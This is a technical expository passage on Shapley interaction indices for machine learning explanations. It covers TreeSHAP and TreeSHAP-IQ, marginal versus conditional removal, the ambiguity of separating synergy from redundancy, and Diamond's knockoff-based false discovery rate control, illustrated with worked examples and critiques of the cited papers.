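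Bordt and von Luxburg also tested the order-1 case in practice. They trained a GAM without interactions on US census data about commuting times and ran Kernel SHAP on it, a general-purpose program that estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. For the feature they plotted, the values lay almost exactly on the GAM's curve.

### Pairs that the function never couples

The same cancellation works for a single pair, however complicated the rest of the model is. Suppose features i and j do not interact, so that f is the sum of a function g that ignores i and a function h that ignores j. For any coalition W of other features, marginal removal gives

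v_g(W + i + j) = v_g(W + j) and v_g(W + i) = v_g(W)

so the four terms of the discrete derivative cancel for g. They cancel for h in the same way, with j in place of i. Every discrete derivative of the pair is therefore zero, and so is the Möbius coefficient of every group that contains both features. Since all the indices are weighted sums of these coefficients, they all give the pair exactly zero, at any order and for any correlation in the data. In x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, for example, the pair {1, 2} gets zero even though both features interact with x₃.

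The two features therefore interact in the function whenever the value is non-zero. They may also interact when it is zero, because positive and negative derivatives can cancel, as they did for the SII in the majority vote.

Conditional removal does not guarantee this. Bordt and von Luxburg use the model x₁ + x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. Knowing x₁ changes the expected value of x₂ from 0 to ρx₁. The pair therefore gets a value of −ρ(x₁ + x₂), and each feature gets 1 + ρ times its own value. At the row (1, 1) with a correlation of 0.8, the pair scores −1.6 and each feature scores 1.8. These values still sum to the prediction of 2, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem.

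### How TreeSHAP computes pairs

For tree models, Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm TreeSHAP avoids going through the coalitions one by one. It uses its own removal rule, called path-dependent removal. The row being explained starts at the root of the tree and follows the branch that matches its value at each split on a known feature. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches, each weighted by the share of training rows that took it. The payoff is the weighted average of the leaves it reaches.

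Running this rule separately for every coalition takes time proportional to TL2^M, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and M the number of features. TreeSHAP follows all coalitions down the tree together:

1. On the way from the root to a leaf, it keeps a list of the different features tested so far. For each one it records the share of training rows that would continue if the feature were missing, and whether the row itself would continue if the feature were known.
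2. It also keeps a separate running weight for each coalition size, because the Shapley formula weights coalitions by size.
3. If a path tests the same feature again, the algorithm takes out the old entry and replaces it with a combined one.
4. At a leaf, it takes each feature out of the list in turn, adds up the weights of the remaining coalitions, and multiplies the total by the leaf's value and by the difference between knowing and not knowing the feature. The result goes into that feature's Shapley value.

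This takes time proportional to TLD², where D is the maximum depth. With 20 features and trees of depth 6, the factor 2^M is about a million and D² is 36.

To compute interactions, TreeSHAP runs twice, as the recursive axiom requires, once with feature j present and once with it absent, and subtracts the second result from the first. Absent means that the value of j is missing, so a patient whose cough feature is absent may still have a cough. In the original fever and cough tree, the average risk is 40 when the patient is known to have a cough, and adding fever raises it to 80, an increase of 40. When the cough value is missing, adding fever raises the average risk from 20 to 40, an increase of 20. The SII is the difference between these increases, which is 20. Repeating this for all M features takes O(TMLD²) time per row.

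### Higher orders with TreeSHAP-IQ

Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, extended this to groups of any size with an algorithm called TreeSHAP-IQ. It starts from the contribution of a single leaf to the payoff of a coalition S:

r · (product of q_i over all i in S)

Here r is the leaf's value multiplied by the branch shares along its path, which is what the leaf contributes when all features are missing. When feature i becomes known, that contribution is multiplied by q_i. This factor is 0 if the row fails any test on i along the path. If the row passes all of them, q_i is 1 divided by the product of the branch shares at those tests. If the path never tests i, q_i is 1.

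The discrete derivative of a group S next to a coalition W is then a product as well:

Δ(S; W) = r · (product of q_i − 1 over i in S) · (product of q_j over j in W)

If a leaf's path never tests some feature in a group, that feature multiplies the leaf's contribution to the group's interaction by 1 − 1 = 0. A leaf therefore contributes only if its path tests every feature in the group.

What remains is to average over W with weights that depend on its size. TreeSHAP-IQ does this with polynomials. For each leaf it forms

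G(y) = r · (product of q_j + y over all features j on the path)

Multiplying out the product groups the coalitions by size, with one power of y for each size. Dividing the product by the factors for the features in S leaves only coalitions of the other features, and a weighted sum of the remaining coefficients gives the average.

Suppose a path tests features a, b and c once each, the row passes all three tests, half of the training rows took each branch, and the leaf's value is 8. Then r is 1, every q is 2, and G(y) = (2 + y)³. For the pair {a, b}, dividing by (2 + y)² leaves 2 + y. The constant term, 2, belongs to the coalition with c, and the coefficient of y, which is 1, belongs to the coalition without it. SII averages the two to give 1.5. The remaining factor, (2 − 1)(2 − 1), is 1, so the leaf adds 1.5 to the pair's SII.

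The algorithm traverses each tree once. On the way down, it multiplies in a factor for each test. On the way back up, it adds the branches' polynomials and updates every group that contains the feature at the current split. For groups of size s, the running time per row is O(TLD · C(M − 1, s − 1)), and storage grows with D² · C(M, s). With 20 features, the binomial factor in the running time is 19 for pairs, 171 for triples and 969 for groups of four. Changing the weights gives other indices, including Shapley–Taylor, but for Faith-Shap it gives only the top-order values.

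Muschalik and colleagues applied TreeSHAP-IQ to seven standard datasets. It was about 10,000 times faster than going through all coalitions on German Credit, which has 20 features, but no faster on California Housing, which has eight. The explanations look sensible. For one Californian district, most of the apparent effect of latitude was an interaction with longitude, meaning that the model used the exact location. For one German loan applicant, interactions faded at order 5 and almost vanished at orders 6 and 7. But nobody knows the true interactions in these datasets, so the evidence that TreeSHAP-IQ computes SII correctly comes from the mathematical proof rather than these experiments.

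Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) compute the SII faster still in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*. They let each of the other features be present with probability p, then average the expected discrete derivative over all p from 0 to 1. In the example above, the expected derivative is 1 + p, which averages 1.5. For pairs, eight well-chosen values of p give the exact average if no path tests more than 17 different features, and in their experiments eight were enough for deeper trees too. Computing all pairs for 100 rows and a model of 1,000 trees took 2.4 seconds, compared with 32.5 for TreeSHAP. For groups of six on another model, the method was about 1,200 times faster than TreeSHAP-IQ. Wettenstein et al. have merged their CPU version into XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees.

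They also found that rounding errors build up in the older algorithm, TreeSHAP, on very deep trees. Beyond a depth of 32, its Shapley values no longer summed reliably to the prediction. Few tabular models have trees that deep.

### The removal rule inside TreeSHAP

A more serious problem is that path-dependent removal is neither marginal nor conditional removal. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) show that it doesn't approximate either in general, even with very large datasets. They also construct two trees that compute the same function but whose features TreeSHAP ranks differently. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result. Marginal Shapley values can't differ between two such trees, because they depend only on the model's inputs and outputs.

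The problem affects interactions too. Take the sum x₁ + x₂ again, this time with two yes-or-no features. Each is 1 in half of the rows, and they agree in 90% of rows. For the row (1, 1), the values are:

| Removal rule | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1, 2) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 | −0.8 |
| Path-dependent, one tree that tests feature 1 first | 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.4 |
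| Path-dependent, one tree that tests feature 2 first | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Path-dependent, two trees with one test each | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

The function never couples the two features, yet TreeSHAP reports an interaction of −0.4 or 0 depending on how training arranged the splits. In the single trees, the feature at the root also gets a Shapley value of 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. TreeSHAP computes these numbers exactly, but the guarantee that uncoupled pairs get zero does not cover its path-dependent removal rule when features are correlated. According to Wettenstein and colleagues, path-dependent removal is the most widely used variant.

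An analyst can use marginal removal with trees instead. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes an exact method that computes the interaction of one group in a single pass over a tree's leaves. The remaining error comes from the background data, the rows that supply replacement values. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) puts "exact" in quotation marks because its formula replaces each expectation with a sample average. Liu and colleagues report that TreeSHAP's marginal version uses at most 100 background rows. Their algorithm, FastPD, makes larger samples practical because its running time grows with the sum of background rows and explained rows, while TreeSHAP's grows with their product.

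A small background sample only partly weakens the case for exactness. If x₂x₃ in the earlier example averaged 1.3 in the sample instead of 1.5, the pair {2, 3} would score 2.3 instead of 2.5. The uncoupled pairs would still score exactly zero as long as every coalition used the same background rows, because the terms cancel within each row.

### The order and the model

The recovery theorem applies only when the order of the explanation is at least as high as the order of the model, which can be high for boosted trees. In Wettenstein and colleagues' small model for Adult, a census dataset with 14 features, the trees have depth 6 and some paths test six different features. Guaranteeing recovery would require an explanation of order 6, with up to 6,475 values for each row. Their large model has paths that test all 14 features, which raises the maximum to 16,383. An order-2 explanation has 105.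 When the explanation's order is lower than the model's, the choice of index again determines where the higher-order terms go, and computing the values exactly doesn't make that choice less arbitrary.

Models trained on the same data can also differ in how much they rely on interactions. Muschalik and colleagues compared several tree models on two rows from each of two datasets. On bike rentals, an XGBoost model that explained 95% of the variance showed strong interactions, while another boosted model that explained 84% showed few. On Adult, XGBoost was more accurate than a random forest but showed weaker interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg found very high degrees of interaction in nearest-neighbor classifiers, which predict from the most similar rows, although these classifiers tended to be less accurate than GAMs with no interactions. Even if each explanation is right about its own model,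 some of the models must misrepresent the interactions in the data.

Lundberg and colleagues trained a survival model on health records of 9,932 Americans and found an interaction between age and blood pressure: high blood pressure raised the predicted risk of death more for younger people. They suggested that high blood pressure may take time to cause fatal complications. The interaction values support the finding about the model's predictions, but the medical explanation is a claim about patients and depends on whether the model learned a real effect.

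## The case that one number cannot separate synergy from redundancy

Critics of the indices can accept that programs such as TreeSHAP compute them correctly and still object to how people read the result. A pairwise value has only a size and a sign, and analysts commonly take a positive sign to mean synergy and a negative sign to mean redundancy or substitution. If very different relations between two features can produce the same value, that reading fails even when the value is exact.

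### An OR and an AND with the same value

An example with marginal removal has two independent binary features, each equal to 1 in half of the rows. One model computes OR, and the row to explain is (1, 1). Another computes AND, and the row to explain is (1, 0).

| | OR at (1, 1) | AND at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| v(1) | 1 | 1/2 |
| v(2) | 1 | 0 |
| v(1, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction of the pair | 1 − 1 − 1 + 3/4 = −1/4 | 0 − 1/2 − 0 + 1/4 = −1/4 |
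| Shapley value of feature 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Shapley value of feature 2 | 1/8 | −3/8 |

With only two features, SII, k-SII, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all give the pair −1/4 in both the OR row and the AND row. In the OR row, the features substitute for each other. In the AND row, feature 1 can't raise the output because feature 2 is 0. The difference matters to anyone acting on the explanation, because changing one feature in the OR row leaves the output at 1, while changing feature 2 in the AND row raises it from 0 to 1.

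Correlation is a third factor that can produce the same number. Under conditional removal, the additive model x₁ + x₂ from the previous section gives −1/4 at the row (1, 1) if the correlation between the features is 0.125. The features in this model neither substitute for nor gate each other.

Baseline removal with a baseline of (0, 0) separates the OR from the AND, with values of −1 and 0, but only because it misses the AND gate's interaction entirely. Feature 2 already equals its baseline value in the AND row, so removing it changes nothing. Enouen and Liu warn that analysts can easily overlook interactions between categorical features in this way.

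The rest of the table also distinguishes the two cases. The pair's value is negative in both rows. In the OR row, the output rises from an average of 3/4 to 1, so the pair's term offsets part of what the single features add. In the AND row, the output falls from an average of 1/4 to 0, so the pair's term contributes to the fall. The sign is easier to interpret alongside the direction of the overall change in the prediction.

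Looking at more rows also helps. The AND gives the pair +1/4 at (1, 1) and (0, 0) and −1/4 at the other two rows. The OR gives the opposite sign in every row.

### What an explanation of fixed order can settle

Enouen and Liu prove two theorems about what such explanations leave out. They imagine an analyst who knows that the model belongs to some set of candidate functions and uses the explanation to answer yes-or-no questions about the model. The analyst can answer every such question from Shapley values if and only if the candidates contain no interactions (Theorem 1), and from Faith-Shap of order k if and only if the candidates contain no interactions among more than k features (Theorem 2). Both theorems assume conditional removal.

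One direction is simple. Without interactions, each feature's Shapley value is its own functional ANOVA term, so the analyst can add up the terms and rebuild the function. To see what goes wrong otherwise, compare these two functions of independent fair yes-or-no features:

x₁ AND x₂

0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ − 0.5

Both functions average 1/4 and output 1 at the row (1, 1), where each feature has a Shapley value of 3/8. If either feature alone changes to 0, its Shapley value becomes −3/8 in both functions. Plotting each feature's Shapley value while changing only that feature would therefore produce identical plots for the two functions, although only one has an interaction.

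The same thing happens one order higher. For the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, order-2 Faith-Shap gives 1/2 to each pair and −1/6 to each single feature. The function

(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/2 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/6

gets exactly the same values, but it has no three-way term. At (1, 1, 0) the product is 0 and the second function is 1/6.

The theorems require an explanation to settle every possible question, but it can still answer narrower ones. Under marginal removal, for example, a non-zero pairwise value proves that the two features interact, however many higher-order terms the model has.

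The formal version of Theorem 1 also restricts the analyst to one row and the rows that differ from it in a single feature. A row's Shapley values sum to its prediction minus the average prediction, so someone with the Shapley values for every row could recover the model up to a constant. At (0, 0), the AND outputs 0 and the additive function outputs −0.5, so the sums of their Shapley values differ. The theorem therefore limits what a local explanation can show, and applies less to Shapley values collected over a whole dataset.

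The OR and the AND have no interactions above order 2, so Theorem 2 doesn't explain the confusion between them. That confusion comes from using one value from one row to judge how two features are related.

### Variance and covariance across the data

Enouen and Liu's covariance test uses all rows. They first check that an interaction exists, which they define as the pair's functional ANOVA term having a variance above zero. They then use the sign of the covariance, C, to distinguish synergy from redundancy.

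C averages, over all rows, the comparison made above between the sign of the pair's term and the direction of the prediction. For OR, the two have opposite signs at (1, 1) and the same sign in the other three rows. The average is +1/16, so this test classifies OR as synergy.

The test has a weakness when features are correlated. For the function x₁ + x₁x₂, with standard normal features and correlation ρ, Enouen and Liu calculate C = 1 − 4ρ². At a correlation of 0.6, C is −0.44, so the test indicates redundancy even though the function contains a product. They explain that, at this correlation, the information the two features share outweighs the information they add jointly.

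The value of −0.44 has another interpretation. Measure predictive power as the variance in the output that the known features explain. With a correlation of 0.6, x₁ alone explains 1 + 2ρ² = 1.72, x₂ alone explains 3ρ² = 1.08, and both explain 2 + ρ² = 2.36. The discrete derivative is

2.36 − 1.72 − 1.08 = −0.44

which equals C. This holds for any model with two features, because the covariance between the output and its best prediction from one feature is the variance that the feature explains. C is therefore a net amount, from which redundancy has already been subtracted. It uses more data than a value from one row, but it still reduces two effects to one number.

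### The check with a GAM

Enouen and Liu also derive a practical check from their theorems. The analyst trains a GAM on the same data and tests whether it can match the black box's accuracy or reproduce its predictions. If a GAM without interactions can do either, they consider ordinary Shapley values generally trustworthy for that dataset. Otherwise, the analyst needs interaction terms or a different kind of explanation.

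The experiments use two tabular datasets. Results for hourly bike rentals, a dataset with 13 features, are given as the share of variance left unexplained. Results for forest cover are given as how often the model predicts the right tree species.

| Model | Bike rentals, unexplained variance | Forest cover, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 6.59% | 80.4% |
| GAM without interactions | 17.4% | 72.4% |
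| GAM with selected interactions | 6.23% | 82.2% |

The best GAM for bike rentals used 20 groups of at most three features, and the best one for forest cover used 50 groups of up to five. For bike rentals, one important pair was the hour and whether it was a working day, because people ride at different times on weekends. Single-feature explanations are inadequate for both datasets, but a moderate number of interaction terms can match the network's accuracy.

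Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. When features are correlated, some additive functions still have pairwise terms in conditional functional ANOVA. Enouen and Liu prove this in their Theorem 3, and the sum x₁ + x₂ of two correlated features is an example. A GAM without interactions would match that model perfectly, but its conditional Shapley values would mix the two features' effects. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that two models use the same interactions. Reproducing the black box's predictions row by row is a stricter check and a better one for an analyst who wants to explain that particular model.

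### Two processes with the same predictive power

The examples so far become distinguishable once the analyst looks at more values or more rows. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, give a case in which more values of the same kind don't help. Their outcome is

Y = X₁ + X₂ + cX₁X₂

where both features are standard normal with correlation β. The payoff v(S) is the variance in Y that the best possible predictor explains when it knows only the features in S.

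If the predictor knows X₁, it expects X₂ to be βX₁. Its best prediction is therefore (1 + β)X₁ + cβX₁². The variance of X₁ is 1, that of X₁² is 2, and the two are uncorrelated, so

v(1) = v(2) = (1 + β)² + 2c²β²

v(1, 2) = 2 + 2β + c²(1 + β²)

These formulas give the following for two processes:

| | c = 0, β = 0 | c = √6, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| v(1) and v(2) | 1 | 5.25 |
| v(1, 2) | 2 | 10.5 |
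| Share explained by one feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share explained by both | 1 | 1 |
| Discrete derivative of the shares | 0 | 0 |

The first process has no interaction and no correlation, while the second has a strong product term and strongly correlated features. Yet every coalition explains the same share of the variance in both, so any index built on these shares must give both processes the same values. Enouen and Liu's covariance is also zero for both.

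The cancellation doesn't require an exotic choice of numbers. Setting 2v(1) equal to v(1, 2) gives

c² = 2β(1 + β)/(1 − 3β²)

so for every correlation between 0 and about 0.577 there is a product term of just the right size. At a correlation of 0.2, c is about 0.74. An exact match would be rare in real data, but partial cancellation is likely to be common, and it makes a strong interaction look weak.

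The result applies to indices built on predictive power, but not to those built on a model's predictions. Suppose two models have each learned one of the processes perfectly, and the analyst uses marginal removal. The pair scores zero in every row for the first process and c(x₁x₂ + β) for the second, which is about 3.67 at the row (1, 1). SHAP interaction values computed this way would therefore tell the two models apart. The example is a serious problem for ranking pairs by how much they improve accuracy together, but much less of one for explaining a model's predictions.

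### Separating interaction from dependence

König and colleagues solve the problem by adding information that the payoffs don't contain. Their method, DIP, compares the best predictor with the best additive one. For two features or two groups of features, it works as follows:

1. Fit the best predictor f of the outcome.
2. Fit the best predictor of the form g₁ + g₂, where g₁ uses only the first group and g₂ only the second.
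3. Call the difference h = f − g₁ − g₂ the pure interaction. Neither group alone can predict any of it.

The discrete derivative of predictive power then splits into two parts:

v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) = Var(h) − D

D = Var(E[g₁ | X₂]) + Var(E[g₂ | X₁]) + 2Cov(g₁, g₂)

Var(h) is the interaction surplus, the part of the joint predictive power that no additive predictor can capture. D is the main-effect dependence. Its first two terms measure how well each group predicts the other group's effect, and its last term measures whether the two effects tend to move in the same direction. D is zero when the groups are independent.

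In the process with c = √6 and β = 0.5, the interaction surplus is 2.70, the two cross-prediction terms total 0.74, and the covariance term is 1.96. The last two sum to 2.70 and cancel the surplus exactly. As shares of the total variance of 10.5, the three values are 0.26, 0.07 and 0.19. All three are zero for the process without interaction or correlation.

Three examples with students' exam points show that the sign can mislead. Each feature is yes for half of the students. The two features agree for 75% of students in the first and third examples and for 25% in the second.

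| Outcome | v(1) | v(2) | v(1, 2) | Discrete derivative | Interaction surplus | Effect of dependence (−D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x₁ + 4x₂ | 9 | 9 | 12 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| 4x₁ + 2x₂ | 2.25 | 0 | 3 | +0.75 | 0 | +0.75 |
| 8 · (x₁ OR x₂) − 1 | 9 | 9 | 15 | −3 | +3 | −6 |

In the second row, x₁ stands for doing homework and x₂ for attending a review session. The session adds two points, but attendance alone predicts nothing because the students who attend are mostly those who did less homework. Knowing both features reveals the benefit, so the discrete derivative is positive although the outcome is a plain sum. Correlation also determines the sign in the third row, where the value is negative although the interaction adds 3 to the joint predictive power.

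König and colleagues also construct three processes with a correlation of 0.5 in which the first feature explains 70% of the variance, the second explains 30%, and the two together explain all of it. By their formulas, the interaction surplus is zero in one process, about 10% of the variance in another and about 27% in the third. All the payoffs and the correlation together therefore still do not determine the interaction surplus.

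The DIP analysis covered 6,496 wines and 20,433 Californian housing districts, and compared each feature with all the others together. Citric acid appeared nearly irrelevant to wine quality on a common importance score, the loss in predictive power when one feature is left out. DIP showed that citric acid is one of the best predictors on its own, but that other features carry the same information. For house prices, longitude and latitude scored highly mainly because of interactions. Nobody knows the true decomposition for either dataset, so the results show that DIP gives sensible answers but cannot confirm that those answers are correct.

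DIP is also limited, because its interaction surplus depends on the data as well as the function. In the process with c = √6, the product term has a variance of 7.5, but only 2.7 counts as interaction because the squares of correlated features can account for part of their product. If the features were uncorrelated, all of the product's variance would count. The method also handles only two groups at a time. A large surplus between longitude and the remaining features shows that longitude interacts with at least one of them, but doesn't identify which ones or the order of the interaction.

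### Three-way XOR and the claim of a limit

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue that signed pairwise scores are the wrong kind of output for describing how features cooperate, which is the strongest claim of the three papers. They prove their main theorem for three-way XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1. The inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the removal rule is marginal.

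The output is 0 or 1 when all three inputs are known, and averages 1/2 when any input is missing. All Möbius coefficients of single features and pairs are therefore zero, and the triple's coefficient is +1/2 or −1/2. SII and order-2 k-SII assign half of the triple's coefficient to each pair, giving +1/4 or −1/4. Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and k-SII give each pair zero when their order is 3 or higher. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that an index must either leave the three-way effect out of its pairwise values or spread it over pairs that have no such effect.

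The proof is correct, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. An index of order 3 also reports a value for the triple, here the full +1/2 or −1/2, so the zeros for the pairs are accurate and no information is lost. Even at order 2, not every index returns zero. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair a third of the triple's coefficient, and Faith-Shap gives each pair half. XOR contains no redundancy, so the theorem doesn't show a synergistic and a redundant relation receiving the same score, as the OR and the AND do. Aghilar and colleagues state that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result and applies to functions whose whole effect lies at order 3 or above.

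Their alternative gives each feature three numbers instead of one. L(S) is the model's average error when only the features in S are known and random draws replace the others. For each coalition C of other features, the gain from adding feature i is L(C) − L(C + i). The three numbers are:

- Uniqueness: the smallest gain over all coalitions.
- Redundancy: the gain when i is added first, minus the smallest gain.
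- Synergy: the largest gain, minus the gain when i is added first.

A feature's uniqueness, redundancy and synergy sum to its largest gain, meaning the most that adding the feature can reduce the model's error. In three-way XOR, the squared error averages 1/2 until all three inputs are known and then drops to 0. Each input therefore has a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1/2.

This method also separates the OR from the AND. Suppose both models predict their rows correctly. In the OR row, either feature lowers the error from 1/4 to 0 when added first and changes nothing when added second, so each has a redundancy of 1/4 and no synergy. In the AND row, feature 2 lowers the error by 1/4 when added first and by 1/2 when added after feature 1, so its uniqueness and synergy are both 1/4. Feature 1 also has a synergy of 1/4, but its uniqueness is −1/4 because knowing it alone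 makes the prediction worse.

However, a single signed number would have been enough to distinguish the OR from the AND if it had measured error instead of output. The joint reduction in error minus the two separate reductions is −1/4 for the OR and +1/4 for the AND.

### The experiments with trained networks

Aghilar and colleagues tested their method on two-layer networks, running each experiment with five random seeds. One dataset was three-way XOR with a fourth, irrelevant feature. Another combined XOR with AND. The third had eight continuous features with assigned roles: a redundant pair, a synergistic pair, a feature with a unique effect and a synergistic triple.

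For the two XOR datasets, the paper divides the combined size of its own uniqueness, synergy and redundancy values by the size of the pairwise index. On three-way XOR, the ratio was about 320 for Shapley–Taylor and 411 to 412 for SII, k-SII and Faith-Shap. On XOR plus AND, it was about 103 for Shapley–Taylor and 111 for the other three.

These ratios are poor evidence that the new method is more accurate. They compare the sizes of different quantities and would grow if the new method just produced larger numbers. They also don't fit the theorem, which gives a ratio of 2, from a synergy of 1/2 and an SII of 1/4. A ratio of 411 requires pairwise values near 0.001, as one would expect if values of +1/4 and −1/4 had canceled in an average over rows. If so, taking absolute values before averaging would remove most of the gap.

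The eight-feature dataset provides a better test because the right answers are known. Aghilar and colleagues measured how closely their estimates correlated with the assigned roles, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Estimate | Correlation with the assigned roles |
|---|---|
| Uniqueness of single features | 0.978 |
| Synergy of single features | 0.846 |
| Redundancy of single features | 0.185 |
| Synergy of pairs | 0.912 |
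| Redundancy of pairs | 0.261 |

The method finds unique and synergistic features well but largely fails to find redundant ones. The redundancy result for single features also varied greatly between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.464. This is a serious weakness for a method meant to separate synergy from redundancy. One likely reason is that marginal removal ignores the dependence between features, so overlap in the data may not appear in the model's errors. Changing how replacement values were drawn also shifted the synergy and redundancy estimates on this dataset by about 0.19 on average.

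### What the full set of values adds

The results differ on what would separate synergy from redundancy. A complete set of Möbius coefficients fully describes the game, but that is enough to tell the two apart only for some games.

| Result | Payoff | Removal rule | What separates the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR and AND | Prediction | Marginal | All payoffs for the one row |
| Theorems of Enouen and Liu | Prediction | Conditional | Higher orders, or values from more rows |
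| Two processes of König and colleagues | Predictive power | Conditional | An additive model fitted for comparison |
| Three-way XOR of Aghilar and colleagues | Prediction | Marginal | The value of the triple |

For explanations of predictions, then, the objection is mainly that analysts report too few values. An analyst can avoid confusing OR with AND by showing the pair's value together with the two single-feature values and the average prediction, which adds only three numbers. Higher-order effects take many more values to report. With 20 features, an order-2 explanation has 210 values per row, an order-3 explanation has 1,350, and the complete set has more than a million. For predictive power, even the complete set can mix synergy with redundancy, and the analyst has to fit another model to separate them.

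## The case that a ranked list needs error control

Scientists often compute interaction values to decide what to study next. A geneticist might average the absolute interaction value of each pair of features over all rows, rank the pairs, and test the top ones in the laboratory. Every interaction index can produce such a ranking, but none comes with a rule for where to cut it off. Describing the model exactly doesn't provide a cutoff. A model trained on finite data also fits some of the noise, so pairs unrelated to the outcome get non-zero values too.

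Having many candidate pairs makes the problem worse. One standard test function has 30 features and therefore 435 pairs, of which 11 interact. If a threshold admitted all 11 and only 5% of the other 424, the list would also contain about 21 false pairs, or about two thirds of the list.

Chen and colleagues argue that interactions found by a model are scientifically valuable only if they can be selected systematically, with the errors controlled. They aim to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false pairs among those reported. With a target of 0.2, at most one in five reported pairs should be false on average, although a single list can contain a larger share. A pair counts as false if its features do not interact in the process that generated the data, even when the index describes the model correctly.

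Statisticians usually control the FDR with p-values. A pair's p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed if the pair were irrelevant, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure turns a list of p-values into a cut-off. Chen and colleagues know of no method that gives meaningful p-values for interactions in machine learning models generally. Their method, Diamond, instead adds fake features to the table and counts how often they appear near the top of the ranking.

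### How Diamond chooses a cut-off

Diamond works in four steps:

1. It generates a fake copy of every feature, known as a knockoff. Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. If income has a correlation of 0.6 with age, for example, the knockoff of income must have the same correlation with age. The generator doesn't use the outcome, so knockoffs add no information about it.
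2. It trains a model on the doubled table, which has 60 columns if the original had 30. Neural networks get an extra first layer that makes each feature compete with its own knockoff.
3. It scores the pairs of columns with an existing importance measure, then removes the part of each score that the two features' individual importance explains. Chen and colleagues call this non-additivity distillation.
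4. It sorts the distilled scores and picks the lowest threshold at which the estimated FDR is still within the target.

Distillation is necessary because many importance measures give a high score to two features that are each important alone, even if they don't interact. Knockoffs are rarely important alone, so pairs that contain them score too low to stand in for false pairs of real features. Diamond models each reported score e(i, j) as

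e(i, j) = s(i, j) + g(e_i) + h(e_j) + b(i, j) + noise

where e_i and e_j are the importance scores of the single features, g and h are smooth curves, and b is a bias specific to the features involved. It fits everything except s with a GAM and keeps what is left over as the interaction.

The model can cause this bias, because boosted trees often split on two important features along the same path even when the outcome is additive, and the sum of the trees is rarely perfectly additive. With marginal removal, SII itself can't cause it, since features that don't interact in the model score exactly zero.

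The threshold uses three counts of the pairs that score above it: O, the pairs of two original features; K, the pairs with at least one knockoff; and KK, the pairs of two knockoffs. The estimate is

estimated FDR = (K − 2·KK) / O

Let K be the number of pairs above the threshold with at least one knockoff, and KK the number with two. If neither feature in a pair matters, the original and knockoff versions are equally likely to reach the list, so KK estimates the number of false original pairs of this kind. If only one feature matters, the other is as likely to be a knockoff as an original, so the number of false original pairs of this kind is estimated by the number of such pairs with a knockoff, K − 3·KK. The two estimates add up to K − 2·KK, and dividing by the number of original pairs above the threshold gives the estimated share that are false. With 40 original pairs, K = 12 and KK =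 2, this is (12 − 4)/40 = 0.2.

This derivation leaves out false pairs in which both features matter but don't interact. The test function with 11 true pairs has 25 such pairs. Diamond relies on distillation to rank them lower, and Chen and colleagues support its error control with simulations, not a proof.

### The simulations and the scores behind them

The simulations used ten functions from Tsang and colleagues that mix single-feature terms with interactions of different orders. Chen and colleagues counted each larger interaction as all the pairs of features within it. Each dataset had 20,000 rows, half of them for training, and 30 features. Only the first 10 features could affect the outcome. Chen and colleagues repeated each experiment 20 times with a target FDR of 0.2.

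Diamond kept the FDR within the target for every type of model, but not when its distillation step was removed. Three simpler procedures also failed to keep it within the target. Two computed p-values by permutation and applied either Benjamini–Hochberg or a more conservative correction. The third estimated an FDR for each single feature and gave every pair the larger of its two features' values.

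These results are easy to mistake for a broad test of Shapley interaction indices, but Chen and colleagues used a different importance measure for each family of models:

| Model | Measure of pairwise importance |
|---|---|
| Feedforward network (MLP) | Expected Hessian |
| FT-Transformer, an attention-based network for tables | Expected Hessian |
| Convolutional network and Kolmogorov–Arnold network | Expected Hessian |
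| XGBoost and LightGBM, two boosted-tree libraries | SHAP interaction values from TreeSHAP |
| Factorization machine, which has explicit pairwise terms | The model's own coefficients |

Expected Hessian, which is not a Shapley interaction index, averages the second derivative of the output with respect to both features along lines from background rows to the row being explained. Only the XGBoost and LightGBM results bear on the Shapley indices, and only on the pairwise SII. For those models, the simulations suggest that SHAP interaction values contain enough information for an error-controlled list, but that the raw values are not safe to use with knockoffs.

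Chen and colleagues also tested how much Diamond depends on good knockoffs, using the feedforward network. Three other knockoff generators gave similar results. When they made knockoffs by shuffling each column separately, which destroys any dependence between features, Diamond still controlled the FDR but found fewer true pairs. They regard the shuffled knockoffs as invalid, but the simulated features appear to be independent draws from a uniform distribution, and a shuffled copy of an independent feature is a valid knockoff. The test therefore provides little evidence about how Diamond performs with bad knockoffs in tables with correlated features, where good knockoffs are also harder to make.

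### Known pairs in fruit fly embryos

For a test on real data, Chen and colleagues used 7,809 stretches of DNA from *Drosophila* embryos. The models predicted whether each stretch is an active enhancer, meaning that it switches on a gene in a particular pattern. The 36 features measured the binding of 23 regulatory proteins and 13 chemical modifications of the proteins that package DNA. Over several decades, biologists have confirmed some physical interactions between the regulatory proteins, so the correct answers are partly known.

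| Model | Known interactions among Diamond's top five pairs |
|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 3 |
| XGBoost and LightGBM | 3 |
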